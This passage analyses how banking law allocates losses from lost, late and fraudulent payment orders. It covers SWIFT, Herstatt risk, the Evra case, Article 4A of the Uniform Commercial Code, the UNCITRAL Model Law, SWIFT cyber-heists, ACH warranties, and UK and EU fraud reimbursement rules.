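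SWIFT replaced the telex in step 2 but did not change the other steps. CHIPS and Fedwire settle dollar payments. In the 1980s, CHIPS calculated each member's net balance, and members settled these balances at the end of the day through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Since 2001, CHIPS has settled payments during the day, using money that members deposit in advance. Fedwire settles each payment individually by moving money between banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve.

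The founders of SWIFT chose to keep messages and settlement apart. Schenk (2024), in *Moving Money*, traces the decision through bank archives. By 1969 at least three groups of European banks were planning computer networks to carry payment messages, and the winning plan came from a consortium that included Barclays and Banque Nationale de Paris. At a meeting in Frankfurt in December 1970, Dresdner Bank proposed building a clearing system at the same time, but most of the others preferred to treat that separately. When central banks asked in 1972 for a place on the steering committee, the commercial banks refused, arguing that a network that only forwarded messages would not affect actual banking. The central banks could join as ordinary members.

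SWIFT became a Belgian cooperative in 1973 and carried its first message in May 1977. Schenk argues that SWIFT's narrow design reduced central banks' incentive to supervise it. As a result, the member banks had to decide among themselves who would pay when a message was lost.

### When is a payment final?

While banks were still building SWIFT, a settlement failure showed why the timing of a payment mattered. The West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange, at 10:30 a.m. New York time on June 26, 1974. Some banks had already paid out on Herstatt's behalf or delivered one currency to it, and were waiting for dollars that would not arrive. Chase Manhattan, which held Herstatt's dollar account, froze payments out of the account but kept accepting payments into it.

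Another German bank, Delbrueck, owed Herstatt dollars under three exchange contracts. It had told its New York bank, Manufacturers Hanover, to pay Herstatt's account $12.5 million that day and $10 million the next. Delbrueck stopped the $10 million payment by telex at 11:30. Manufacturers sent the $12.5 million through CHIPS at 11:36 and 11:37. Delbrueck tried to get it back by telephone at about noon but failed, and Chase formally credited the money to Herstatt at nine that evening.

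Delbrueck sued Manufacturers for failing to reverse the payments. The claim depended on whether the payments had become final before noon or only at nine in the evening. In *Delbrueck & Co. v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust Co.* (1979), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, chose the earlier time. According to the court's account, which Tallackson and Vallejo reproduce, a payment became final when an operator at Manufacturers pressed a release key and the clearinghouse's computer recorded the payment, debited one bank, credited the other and printed a ticket at Chase. Manufacturers could not stop the payment after that.

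CHIPS had no specific rule on finality in 1974, so the court inferred one, reasoning that all the members must have thought a released payment was final. Delbrueck itself had seemed to think so, since its first telex tried to stop only the next day's payment. The court also compared a released payment to a cheque that a bank has accepted and to the assignment of a debt. *Exchange Losses from International Electronic Funds Transfers* (Santa Lucia, 1988) notes that the clearinghouse changed its rules after Herstatt to allow revocation. The court took the change as a sign that payments had been irrevocable before.

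In London the same principle worked in Delbrueck's favour. Herstatt had instructed Barclays to pay Delbrueck £120,000 on June 26, and Barclays credited the money that day even though Herstatt's account was slightly overdrawn. The next day, after learning that Herstatt had failed, Barclays reversed the credit. An English judge held that the payment was complete once Barclays had credited it, so Delbrueck kept the money.

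Other courts chose different moments. Santa Lucia lists the release of the message, its receipt, the crediting of the account, and the notice to the payee that the money is there. The court's choice determines who is exposed if a bank fails the same day.

A finality rule determines who bears the loss, but it doesn't remove the exposure during the hours when one side has paid and the other has not. This exposure, now usually called Herstatt risk, persisted long after Herstatt failed. According to Schenk, the New York banks suspended CHIPS after the failure, and the average value of its payments did not recover until 1986. When central banks surveyed 63 international banks about their exposure at the end of 1993, only 11% were measuring it properly, rising to 39% by the end of 1997.

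Central banks asked the industry for years to solve the problem. The industry acted after they threatened to refer the matter to the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, which could have required banks to hold more capital against the risk. Two rival schemes then merged in 1997 to form CLS (Continuous Linked Settlement) Bank. It opened in 2002, 28 years after Herstatt's failure, with 39 banks and seven currencies. Each member pays in what it owes on the day's trades after netting, and CLS settles both sides of a trade together, so neither party pays without being paid. By 2013 it was settling about half of daily foreign exchange turnover.

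### SWIFT's own rules

SWIFT set out its liability rules in a special newsletter dated April 1979, almost two years after the first message. They covered one kind of loss, the interest that a bank lost when a payment arrived late. Santa Lucia gives the allocation, which looks like this in outline:

| Who owed the interest | In which cases |
|---|---|
| Sending bank | SWIFT had not acknowledged the message or had reported it undelivered; the format was wrong; the bank was slow to react to a notice that another bank or a SWIFT centre was down |
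| Receiving bank | It did not follow the payment date in the message; it was slow to react to system messages; it did not properly check the sequence numbers of incoming messages |
| SWIFT | It acknowledged a message but neither delivered it nor reported it undelivered; it or its staff failed to perform; it did not promptly warn members of a breakdown |

In each case the loss falls on whoever could have noticed the problem. A sender that has no acknowledgement knows it must try again. A receiver that gets messages 41, 42 and 44 knows to ask about 43. Once SWIFT has acknowledged a message, the sender can do little more, so the risk passes to SWIFT. In most electronic purchase orders, an acknowledgement proved only that the document had arrived in good form.

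The compensation was small, though. If both banks denied fault, they had to bring a joint claim to SWIFT on the sending bank's behalf. Each loss had to exceed 100,000 Belgian francs, roughly $3,400 at 1979 exchange rates, and a bank could not combine losses to reach that sum. At 8% annual interest, a payment one day late had to be larger than about $15 million to qualify, and a $27,000 payment had to be missing for a year and a half. A bank whose claim SWIFT rejected paid a charge of 30,000 francs, though it could take the dispute to arbitration in Brussels. SWIFT budgeted 20 million francs a year for all claims, so if accepted claims came to 40 million, each claimant received half of its claim.

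Santa Lucia objects that SWIFT judged claims against itself, which gave the members as a group a reason to keep payouts low. The rules also provided no way to enforce a ruling against a member bank and left terms such as failing "to react promptly" undefined. But they spread the losses from SWIFT's mistakes over all its members and kept small disputes out of court. The rules may have been a sensible bargain for a cooperative of banks that expected to be on both sides of such claims over the years.

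Neither SWIFT nor CHIPS had a rule covering exchange losses, which can be much larger than lost interest. In Santa Lucia's example, a Swiss bank sends a German bank $1 million through CHIPS on a Friday, when a dollar buys four marks. The payment arrives on Monday, when a dollar buys three. The German bank has lost a million marks, or about $333,000 at Monday's rate, while interest for those three days at 8% would be about $660. CHIPS disclaimed all liability for delay, even when its own system caused it.

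SWIFT's rules also did not help a customer like Hyman-Michaels, because only banks belonged to the network. A customer who lost a contract because of a late payment had to take the claim to court.

### The lost telex

Hyman-Michaels had nearly lost the *Pandora* once before. Charter rates rose sharply after it hired the ship in June 1972, and the owner wanted to get out of the contract, which let the owner cancel if a payment was late. In October Hyman-Michaels mailed a cheque from Chicago the day before the money was due in Geneva, to keep the use of the cash for about two more weeks. The owner cancelled. Arbitrators kept the charter in force because the owner had given no warning, and Hyman-Michaels went back to paying by wire.

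On April 25, 1973, Hyman-Michaels told Continental to send $27,000 that was arguably due by the close of the next day. Swiss Bank's main telex line was busy for an hour, so Continental's operator sent the message to a machine in Swiss Bank's foreign exchange department, where junior dealers handled the messages. The machine signalled receipt, but either it had run out of paper or somebody failed to pass the message on. Nobody ever found out which. The shipowner cancelled the charter again on the morning of April 27. Continental and Swiss Bank searched for the message for days, and Swiss Bank did not try to deliver the money until May 2. This time the arbitrators sided with the owner, because Hyman-Michaels could have sent a duplicate payment as soon as it heard of the problem.

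Hyman-Michaels sued Swiss Bank, with which it had no contract. In 1981 a federal judge in Chicago found that the bank had been negligent, partly because it kept no log of incoming messages, and awarded $2.1 million. About $16,000 of that was the cost of the arbitration, and the rest was lost profit.

The Seventh Circuit reversed the award in 1982. Judge Richard Posner wrote for the court that there was no direct loss. The $27,000 was safe, the account it came from paid no interest, and nobody had charged a fee. Hyman-Michaels sought only consequential damages, so the case depended on *Hadley v. Baxendale*. Swiss Bank knew from earlier telexes that the money was for the hire of a ship, but it did not know when payment was due, how valuable the charter had become, or that the owner was looking for an excuse to cancel.

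Posner relied on an Illinois case about a gambler who wired a friend $200 to bet on a horse. Western Union misdirected the money, so the bet was not placed. The horse won, but the gambler could not recover the $1,450 profit he would have made. Western Union had admitted negligence, so Posner concluded that negligence by Swiss Bank did not widen its liability.

He also thought that Hyman-Michaels could have avoided the loss most cheaply. At 8%, sending $27,000 one day earlier costs about $6 in interest, or about $142 a year for two payments a month. The real cost was probably lower, since the account paid no interest. This was a very cheap precaution for a charter worth $2 million, and the company had every reason to take it after nearly losing the same ship six months before.

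The trial judge had found no negligence by Hyman-Michaels and thought Swiss Bank could tell from the use of a wire alone that the payment mattered. Miles (2007), in *Posner on Economic Loss in Tort*, thinks two older Illinois cases fit that view better. In one, a telegraph company garbled the quantity in a coffee trader's order and had to pay his lost profit, although it did not know the market price or even which commodity he was trading. In the other, a company misdirected an insurer's message cancelling a fire policy, the building burned down, and the insurer recovered. Posner distinguished both cases because the companies had more information than Swiss Bank and the plaintiffs had not been careless. Miles finds it hard to accept that the companies had more information, and the distinction seems to depend mostly on the plaintiffs not having been careless.

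Most of the $2.1 million that Hyman-Michaels lost was another company's gain. Hyman-Michaels no longer needed the *Pandora* for its own scrap, and by April 1973 it was subletting the ship at about twice what it paid. Once the charter ended, the owner could collect the higher rate instead. If the court had charged Swiss Bank the full sum, it would have pushed banks to spend more on precautions than the mistake had cost society as a whole.

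In *Central Coordinates v. Morgan Guaranty Trust* (1985), a New York court followed *Evra*. An investor had wired $91,500 to exercise share options, some of which expired on July 14. Morgan received the money on July 11 and credited it to the next bank, but did not tell that bank until after closing time on July 14. The court refused damages for the lapsed options. The sender had allowed three days, so it is harder to call it careless than the sender in *Evra*.

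### From the New Payments Code to Article 4A

These cases left many questions open, and the existing statutes did not settle them. Article 4 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which dealt with cheques, barred consequential damages unless the bank had acted in bad faith. But it applied to an "item", meaning an instrument for the payment of money, and the few courts that considered the question held that a wire was not one. Florida and Georgia changed their definitions to include electronic messages. Under the Federal Reserve's regulation for Fedwire, a Reserve Bank that carelessly failed to credit a payment was liable only to the bank that had sent it the order.

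According to Tallackson and Vallejo, a bank's lawyer in 1986 still could not say whether a customer could make the bank liable simply by attaching a warning about what would happen if the money was late. The lawyer also could not say whether the warning counted if only a clerk in the wire room read it, or whether the bank could refuse the order or charge more for it.

The sponsors of the Uniform Commercial Code had set a committee to work on electronic payments in 1977. Its New Payments Code, which reached a third draft in 1983, would have put cheques and wires under a single set of rules so that the law would not favour one way of paying over another. It failed to win enough support. Tallackson and Vallejo thought that the drafters had rewritten the law of cheques, which worked well enough, and had pressed too hard for uniformity, since a company that wires money probably wants something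 different from a person who writes a cheque. They also worried that any statute might fix the rules in place while the technology was still changing, but on balance they favoured having one.

The next attempt was narrower. Article 4A of the Code, which the sponsors finished in 1989, covers transfers between businesses and banks but excludes those that federal consumer law already governs. Such a text normally takes effect slowly, as each state passes it. But the Federal Reserve adopted Article 4A for all Fedwire payments from January 1, 1991, and New York's version, which governed CHIPS payments, took effect the same day. The two systems carried most large dollar payments, so Article 4A covered most of that business before many states had voted on it.

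Under Section 4A-402, if the payee's bank never accepts a payment order for the payee, the sender does not have to pay, and a sender that has already paid gets the money back with interest. Each bank in the chain has the same right against the next one, and banks cannot contract out of this. If a middle bank fails while holding the money, however, the loss falls on whoever first insisted on using that bank. The European Commission's model contract for electronic orders similarly puts the risk of an imposed intermediary on the party that imposed it.

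Under Section 4A-305, a bank that causes a transfer to arrive late owes interest for the period of the delay. It owes consequential damages only if it has expressly agreed to them in writing. A customer who demands the interest, is refused, and then sues and wins can also recover reasonable legal fees, which helps when the sum alone would not justify hiring a lawyer.

If Swiss Bank had accepted the order and paid the shipowner three days late, the interest at 8% would have been

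$27,000 × 0.08 × 3/365 ≈ $17.75.

The trial judge's award was about 118,000 times as much.

### The argument over the $18

Under *Hadley*, a customer who warned the bank might still recover consequential losses. Section 4A-305 gives such warnings no effect without the bank's written agreement, which answers Tallackson and Vallejo's question. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in 1985, limiting the Reserve Banks' liability to immediate losses and excluding consequential ones "even if such consequences were foreseeable".

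The drafters explained in the official comment to the section that wire transfers are useful because they are fast and cheap, and that unlimited liability would make them slow and expensive. The comment cites a brief filed in *Evra*, in which the banking industry argued that no bank would risk millions in liability for a $3.25 fee. The drafters added that the sender can best judge the risk, can send the money early, and can ask the payee whether it has arrived.

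The point about fees is not conclusive. If one wire in a million led to a claim like Hyman-Michaels's, the average cost would be $2.10 per wire. That is a lot to add to a $3.25 fee, but a bank could charge it. The better objection is that customers who send routine payments would be paying to insure the few with a great deal at stake. Miles explains why a rule against recovery may suit that situation. Suppose a bank has 1,000 business customers and a late payment would be ruinous for ten of them. If the bank were liable for all losses, the other 990 would want to negotiate less cover for a lower fee. If it were liable only for interest, only the ten would need to negotiate, and their requests would tell the bank which customers face ruinous losses.

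This depends on whether the ten can buy what they ask for. A large company with a treasury department might be able to negotiate a written promise from its own bank. It would be much harder to get one from a correspondent bank it has never dealt with, such as Swiss Bank, which lost the telex.

The cap also weakens the bank's reason to be careful. If one message in ten thousand goes astray and the bank owes only $18 for each, its expected liability is less than a fifth of a cent per message. The bank then has a financial reason not to keep a log that costs ten cents a message, even if the log would save its customers $2. It has more reason to be careful with very large payments, since one day's interest on $100 million at 8% is almost $22,000. The rule is weakest for a small payment on which a great deal depends, as in *Evra*. A sender that knows the danger can protect itself by paying early.

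Under Article 4A, a middle bank normally accepts a payment order by carrying it out, and it has no duty to accept unless it has expressly agreed to handle the order. A bank that mislays a telex may therefore owe nothing for the delay, not even the $18. The sender still gets its money back if the transfer is never completed.

There seems to be no public count of late and lost transfers before and after 1991, so it is hard to say whether the statute made banks more or less careful. SWIFT's acknowledgements and message numbers had already dealt with the failure that led Hyman-Michaels to lose its ship, because a gap in the numbers shows that a message is missing even if the printer has no paper.

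### The United Nations version

UNCITRAL decided in 1986 to draft model rules on the same subject and adopted its Model Law on International Credit Transfers in 1992. The Model Law applies when a sending bank and the bank receiving its order are in different countries, and it has force only in countries that enact it. Its text (UNCITRAL, 1994) is close to Article 4A on the main points. Article 14 of the Model Law provides for a refund with interest if a transfer is not completed. Article 17 makes a bank that causes a delay pay interest, and the bank cannot use its standard terms to reduce what it owes an ordinary customer.

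The Model Law and the American rule treat a lost order differently. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, an intermediary bank that has received payment must normally give notice if it rejects an order, and if it doesn't do so in time, it is treated as having accepted the order. Swiss Bank's silence could therefore have counted as acceptance, and it would then have had to make the payment and pay interest for the delay. That seems fairer than the American rule, because a bank that loses a message is treated no better than one that reads it and does nothing.

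Consequential damages may also be available in some cases. Article 18 makes interest the only remedy for delay unless the bank meant to cause the loss, or acted recklessly while actually knowing that loss was likely. A warning from the customer might help to prove that knowledge. Swiss Bank would still not have owed consequential damages, because nobody there knew what loss the missing sheet of paper would cause.

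## Who pays when a bank carries out a fraudulent payment order?

Swiss Bank lost the Hyman-Michaels telex by accident, and the $27,000 itself was never in danger. When a thief writes the payment order, the whole sum can disappear within hours, and the law has to decide whether the bank or its customer bears the loss. Under Article 4A of the American Uniform Commercial Code, the bank bears it by default, but can pass it to the customer by proving that it checked the order in a reasonable way. A customer who is tricked into giving the order personally normally bears the loss, though Britain changed that rule for many payments in 2024.

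*Liability for Lost or Stolen Funds* (Koh, 1989) cites a 1984 study of 207 wire transfer incidents in which the average loss was $942,450. The estimate for the study's most recent years was $1.6 million. The causes ranged from careless clerks to organised fraud. In May 1988 an employee of First Chicago National Bank and six accomplices sent nearly $70 million to two banks in Austria, but officials discovered the fraud before the group could collect the money.

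The leading case from those years is *Bradford Trust v. Texas American Bank-Houston* (1986). Two con artists agreed to buy nearly $800,000 of rare coins and gold from a Houston dealer and pay by wire. They then sent a forged letter to Bradford Trust, the Boston agent for a mutual fund, with instructions to sell $800,000 of Frank Rochefort's holding and wire the proceeds to "Frank Rochefort", account 057-141, in Houston. The account was the dealer's. Bradford skipped its own security checks and had the money sent. Texas American credited the account without noticing that the name was wrong, and telephoned the dealer to say that the money had arrived. The dealer handed over the coins, which nobody recovered.

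The trial judge found both institutions negligent and split the loss equally. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the whole loss on the sending side, because the party that dealt with the forgers was best placed to stop them and because completed payments should be final. Koh agrees that splitting the loss was a mistake, since banks can price or insure a risk more easily when they know which of them bears it. But Koh thinks the court chose the wrong bank, because the Houston bank could see the mismatch. Federal judges in Illinois had let the sending side sue the receiving bank on very similar facts, including in a case about $2 million sent to a "John Bushman" who had no account there.

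### The test for an order the customer never gave

Suppose a thief, posing as the hardware chain that orders heaters, tells the chain's bank to wire $200,000 abroad, and the bank does so. New York's versions of sections 4A-202 and 4A-203, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) and *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, lead a court through five questions:

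1. Did the chain authorise the order, itself or through somebody with power to act for it? If so, the chain pays.
2. If not, had the chain and the bank agreed on a security procedure for checking that orders are genuine? If they had not, the bank bears the loss.
3. Was the procedure commercially reasonable? If it was not, the bank bears the loss.
4. Can the bank prove that it followed the procedure, obeyed any limits the chain had set on payments, and acted in good faith? If it cannot, the bank bears the loss.
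5. Can the chain prove that the thief had no help from anyone it had entrusted with payments, no access to its systems and no information from a source it controlled? If it can, the bank bears the loss. Otherwise the chain does.

Judges decide the third question as a matter of law. They look at what the customer asked for, the size, type and frequency of its usual orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A password may be enough for a company that sends one small wire a month but far too little for one that sends fifty large ones.

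In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit held that a Maine bank's security procedure was unreasonable. Thieves had used a building firm's password and security answers to order about $589,000 in payments in May 2009. The bank's software had scored the payments as unusually risky, but nobody looked at the scores. The bank also asked its security questions for every payment over one dollar, which gave a thief recording the customer's keystrokes many chances to capture the answers.

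The customer bore the loss in *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014). The bank had offered to require two employees to approve each payment. The customer, a Missouri company that held money for property sales, declined twice, and thieves then wired $440,000 of its money to Cyprus. Article 4A treats the procedure a customer picks as reasonable if the customer first refused a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by orders that pass the procedure it picked. This puts the loss on the party that turned down the inexpensive precaution, which is what a least-cost rule should do.

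Good faith under the Code requires both honesty and "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing", and in *Experi-Metal v. Comerica* (2011) a federal judge in Michigan held that Comerica had not met those standards. An employee of Experi-Metal had typed login details into a fake website, and Comerica then let through 93 payment orders in a few hours, though the company rarely sent any. Comerica had to refund about $560,000 even though it had followed its security procedure.

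Most hacked companies will probably fail at the fifth question, because it does not matter whether the customer was at fault. A company whose bookkeeper opened an infected attachment has to bear the loss, and so does one with excellent defences whose password was stolen. The customer also has to prove that the thief did not get in through the customer, which few victims can do. The exception mainly helps when the leak was at the bank.

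A bank that bears the loss must refund the customer with interest under *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-204* (Public.Law). A customer who carelessly fails to report the problem within a reasonable time of at most 90 days loses the interest but not the refund. A separate section of Article 4A bars objections made more than one year after the bank's notice of the payment.

Banks cannot use contracts to avoid most of these rules. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, customers accept responsibility for every request in their name, "whether or not authorized", if Citibank acted in good faith and kept to the agreement. The clause applies only as far as the law permits, and Article 4A permits much less than the wording suggests. A bank may agree to bear more of the loss, but it may not drop the requirement of a reasonable procedure. A November 2026 update also refers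 customers to terms on their responsibility for AI agents they use with online banking.

The commercial reasonableness test gives both the bank and its customer a reason to take precautions, unlike a rule that always puts the loss on the same side. But nobody knows whether a procedure is commercially reasonable until a judge has ruled on it, often years after the theft, and a company that has lost $30,000 can hardly afford to sue.

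### When the name and the account number disagree

The order in *Bradford Trust* named one person but gave another's account number, which raised a separate problem. A 1987 draft of Article 4A put the loss on the receiving bank, as Koh wanted. But under section 4A-207 of the final version (New York State Senate, *Misdescription of Beneficiary*, 2025), the payee's bank may rely on the number without checking it against the name, unless it knows that the two identify different people.

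If the bank unknowingly pays the wrong person, the loss goes back to the originator, who gave the first payment order. An originator that is a bank has to pay. A business or private originator can avoid the loss if the person paid had no right to the money, unless its bank proves that the originator had been told that banks may pay by account number. Banks can give this notice in their account forms, so the customer usually bears the loss. The customer can sue the recipient, if that person can be found and still has any of the money.

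The sender is also responsible for errors by a messaging firm. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-206*, a communication system that carries an order to a bank counts as the sender's agent, so if the system changes the order, the changed version binds the sender. The rule does not apply to the Federal Reserve's system.

The Seventh Circuit's *Approved Mortgage Corporation v. Truist Bank* (2024) shows how hard it can be to hold a bank liable when it allegedly did know. In summer 2021, hackers broke into the computers of Approved Mortgage, an Indiana lender, and changed its instructions for paying off two customers' loans at another company. A title company acting for the lender passed the altered instructions to its own bank, BankUnited, which sent $217,108 and then $333,537 to Truist. The instructions named Truist as the payee, but the account number belonged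 to a company called AER Operations. Less than two weeks earlier, Truist had stopped another wire to the same account because it suspected fraud. Its staff still soon gave AER's agent $546,658 in cashier's cheques, which others turned into cryptocurrency. Approved Mortgage paid off the loans with its own money.

The Seventh Circuit took the lender's allegations as true because the case was at an early stage. It held that section 4A-207 has no remedy of its own. If Truist knew of the mismatch, the transfer was never completed, and the remedy is the refund in section 4A-402, which each sender can claim only from the bank it paid. Approved Mortgage had taken over the title company's claim, so it could seek that refund only from BankUnited, which nobody accused of doing anything wrong. BankUnited could then claim from Truist. The judges accepted that this burdens innocent banks, but said the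 drafters had chosen it so that a failed transfer would be reversed one payment at a time, in order.

The appeals court revived Approved Mortgage's negligence claim against Truist, but only for the cashier's cheques. Article 4A covers a bank's acceptance of a transfer, but not what the bank lets a suspicious customer do with the money afterwards. The trial judge still had to decide whether Truist owed Approved Mortgage any duty of care under Indiana law.

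The Fourth Circuit interpreted "know" a year later, in *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025). A metal company received an email, apparently from a supplier, with new bank details, and sent four payments totalling $558,869 to a stranger's account. The credit union's software recorded warnings that the names did not match, but it produced so many warnings every day that nobody read them. The trial judge made the credit union pay. The Fourth Circuit reversed because the statute requires actual knowledge, and an unread warning does not amount to that.

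This gives banks a bad incentive to ignore their warnings, since they may become liable if they read them. Texas law goes further by also letting the bank rely on the number whenever it processes the transfer fully automatically (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 4A.207*).

The rule made more sense in 1989, when a clerk had to read each name to check it. According to Koh, UNCITRAL argued at the time that payment by number alone was fast, reliable and cheap. Software can now compare names at almost no cost, although it will raise false alarms over nicknames and trading names. Since October 2025, European law has required banks in the euro area to compare the name with the account number before the payer confirms a transfer, and to let the payer judge any mismatch. A bank that skips the check and sends the money to the wrong account has to refund it, while a payer who sees the warning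 and goes ahead takes the risk. Showing the warning to the payer seems a better use of the information, because the payer knows better than the payee's bank whom the money is for.

### Thieves inside SWIFT

A SWIFT message carries cryptographic proof of which bank's terminal sent it, but not of who was using the terminal. In 2015 thieves got into the computers of Banco del Austro, in Ecuador, and sent genuine-looking SWIFT orders to Wells Fargo, which held the bank's dollars in the United States. Wells Fargo paid out about $12 million.

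Banco del Austro sued Wells Fargo, and Judge Lewis Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled on the early motions in *Banco Del Austro, S.A., v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2016). The contract named SWIFT's authentication as the security procedure, and Banco del Austro did not deny that Wells Fargo had followed it. It argued that other clauses, including a general one applying New York law, required Wells Fargo to do more. Kaplan rejected this argument, and he dismissed the negligence claim because section 4A-202 already fully allocates losses from unauthorised transfers.

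The claim under section 4A-202 survived. Kaplan said that he could not yet rule that SWIFT "with nothing more" was a commercially reasonable procedure for these two banks. He would first have needed to study SWIFT's manual and the evidence about the system's weaknesses. The answer mattered because the thieves had come in through Banco del Austro's own computers, so the fifth question would have gone against that bank. It could win only by showing that the procedure was unreasonable or that Wells Fargo had not acted in good faith.

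No court decided which bank was liable. The two banks settled in February 2018, less than a month before the trial date, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Settles With Ecuadorian Bank Over 2015 Cyber Heist Case*. The law firm Freshfields noted in *Who pays for SWIFT hacks?* that the judge had not decided the issues on summary judgment either, and that the parties had filed their arguments on it under seal.

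The theft from Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, was larger. In February 2016 thieves used its SWIFT connection to send 35 orders, for almost $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. Bangladesh recovered the $20 million sent to Sri Lanka, on an order that misspelled the payee's name. The other $81 million went to accounts in fake names at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila, and most of it disappeared into casinos. The Philippine authorities have returned $15 million, and the Daily Observer reports that about $66.4 million has not been recovered.

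Bangladesh Bank reached an agreement with the New York Fed, without testing the Fed's security procedure in court, and pursued RCBC. SecurityWeek mentioned the agreement in a report on the suit Bangladesh was about to file in 2019. RCBC's defence is that it was only the payee's bank and did not carry out the forged instructions.

The claim has moved slowly. Bangladesh Bank first sued in federal court in Manhattan in 2019, then in a New York state court in May 2020. A state appeals court dismissed the claims for conversion (wrongful taking of property) in February 2024 but let the case against RCBC go ahead, according to The Daily Star's *NY court allows BB’s lawsuit over reserve heist to proceed*. In January 2026, the judge dealt with the forty-sixth motion in the case, about which documents to seal (New York State Courts, 2026). In Dhaka, a court gave the police their hundredth extension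 to submit their criminal investigation report, bdnews24.com (2026) reported in Bangla on November 25. More than ten years after the theft, Bangladesh Bank still bears most of the loss because no court has shifted it to anyone else.

SWIFT maintained throughout that thieves had broken into its customers' computers, not its own network. Its 1979 rules had covered lost interest, and it did not extend them to stolen money. In May 2016 it announced the Customer Security Programme. The first version, from 2017, had 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls, such as separating the payment terminal from the office network and asking operators for a second proof of identity. Every user had to declare by the end of 2017 whether it complied. SWIFT can report non-compliant users to their supervisors, and a bank can ask to see another user's declaration before dealing with it.

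The controls should make theft harder, but meeting them all does not improve a bank's position under section 4A-203 if a thief still gets in through its systems. It is hard to tell whether thefts fell. SWIFT reported in 2019 that the typical fraudulent order had dropped from $10 million or more to between $250,000 and $2 million. Better defences might explain the drop, or thieves might have learned to request amounts that attract less scrutiny. Banco de Chile lost about $10 million through SWIFT in 2018, after the first deadline had passed.

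### The bank that lets the payment in

The automated clearing house (ACH), the American network for routine payments such as payroll and bills, has a much simpler rule. Many ACH payments are debits, in which the payee's bank asks the payer's bank for the money. The payer's bank sees the request but not the payer's consent, and calling the payer to check each request would cost more than many of the payments are worth.

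Nacha, the association that writes the rules for the ACH network, requires the bank that puts an entry into the network to warrant to the other banks that the entry is authorised. If it is not, that bank must cover their losses, however careful it was.

Suppose a gym goes on charging a former member $60 a month. She tells her bank, which refunds her and sends the debit back, normally within 60 days. The gym's bank returns the $60 and takes it out of the gym's account. If the gym has closed and its account is empty, the gym's bank loses the money. Nobody has to prove carelessness, so the rule works even for $60. The gym's bank can also limit such losses, because it chose the gym as a customer and can hold back a reserve or close the account. Nacha looks into any business whose unauthorised debits exceed 0.5% of its total debits.

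Businesses get less time than consumers. A company's bank has two banking days to return an unauthorised debit, and after that it has to rely on the warranty. Since 2021, banks have had one year to claim under the warranty for a business account and two years for a consumer account, with some extra time for a series of debits.

If SWIFT's members had given each other this warranty, it would have been clear at once that Banco del Austro and Bangladesh Bank had to bear the losses, since the orders entered the network through their terminals. This would have avoided years of litigation, but it would also have left Wells Fargo and the New York Fed with little financial reason to question a strange order. The New York Fed's staff did question most of the orders from Dhaka, which is why the Fed paid out $101 million instead of almost $1 billion.

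### Payers who are tricked

The warranty and the security procedure test both concern payments that the account holder did not authorise. Many thieves now persuade the account holder to pay instead of hacking the account. A caller pretends to be from the bank's fraud department, or an email gives new account details for a familiar supplier. Because the payer gives the order, Article 4A treats it as authorised, and the payer bears the loss.

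The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023). Fraudsters had convinced Fiona Philipp that she was helping an investigation, and she instructed Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The court held that a bank has no general duty to refuse a clear instruction from its own customer on the ground that the customer may have been deceived. It left regulators and Parliament to decide whether victims should get their money back.

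Under a law passed by Parliament, the Payment Systems Regulator has since October 7, 2024 required British payment firms to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The victim's firm normally has to pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It then recovers half from the firm that received the money. It can refuse to pay if it proves that the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but it can't refuse for negligence if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

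The equal split matches the one the trial judge ordered in *Bradford Trust*, except that it does not require a finding of fault. It gives the receiving firm a reason to check who is opening accounts, which section 4A-207 largely fails to do. The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it shortly before the scheme began. It estimates that the lower cap still covers over 99% of claims, but only about 90% of their value. Philipp would have received nothing even under the higher cap, because the scheme does not cover payments abroad.

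Victims seem to get more of their money back under the rule. According to the regulator, firms returned 86% of the money lost in covered cases in the first three months. In 2023, when reimbursement was mostly voluntary, they returned 67% of all losses of this kind, though the two figures do not cover quite the same cases. There is less evidence that the rule has reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 8% fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose 12% to £257.5 million.

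The European Union has chosen a narrower rule. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. A bank would have to refund a customer who paid a fraudster impersonating that bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. Firms that lack proper fraud checks would also be liable for the resulting losses. An online platform, though outside the payment network, would have to compensate the firm that refunded the victim if the platform knew of fraudulent content and left it up. Someone who pays a fake landlord would not get an automatic refund like Britain's. The regulation's main rules apply only after a transition period.

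In the United States, the argument is over the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. It also requires banks to investigate within set deadlines, often crediting the customer in the meantime. The Act has an exclusion for wire transfers, which banks had long read as covering every stage of a consumer's wire. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, challenged that reading in a suit against Citibank over online thefts of customers' savings by wire.

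The dispute is over whether a wire is one transfer or several. In *New York v. Citibank, N.A.*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, supported James, arguing that the exclusion covers only the leg between banks. On that reading, the customer's online instruction to debit the account is a separate transfer under the Act. Judge Paul Oetken largely agreed in January 2025 and treated a wire as three transfers, according to Payments Dive. Citibank regards it as one, and six banking groups warned of "profound consequences" if courts do not treat it that way.

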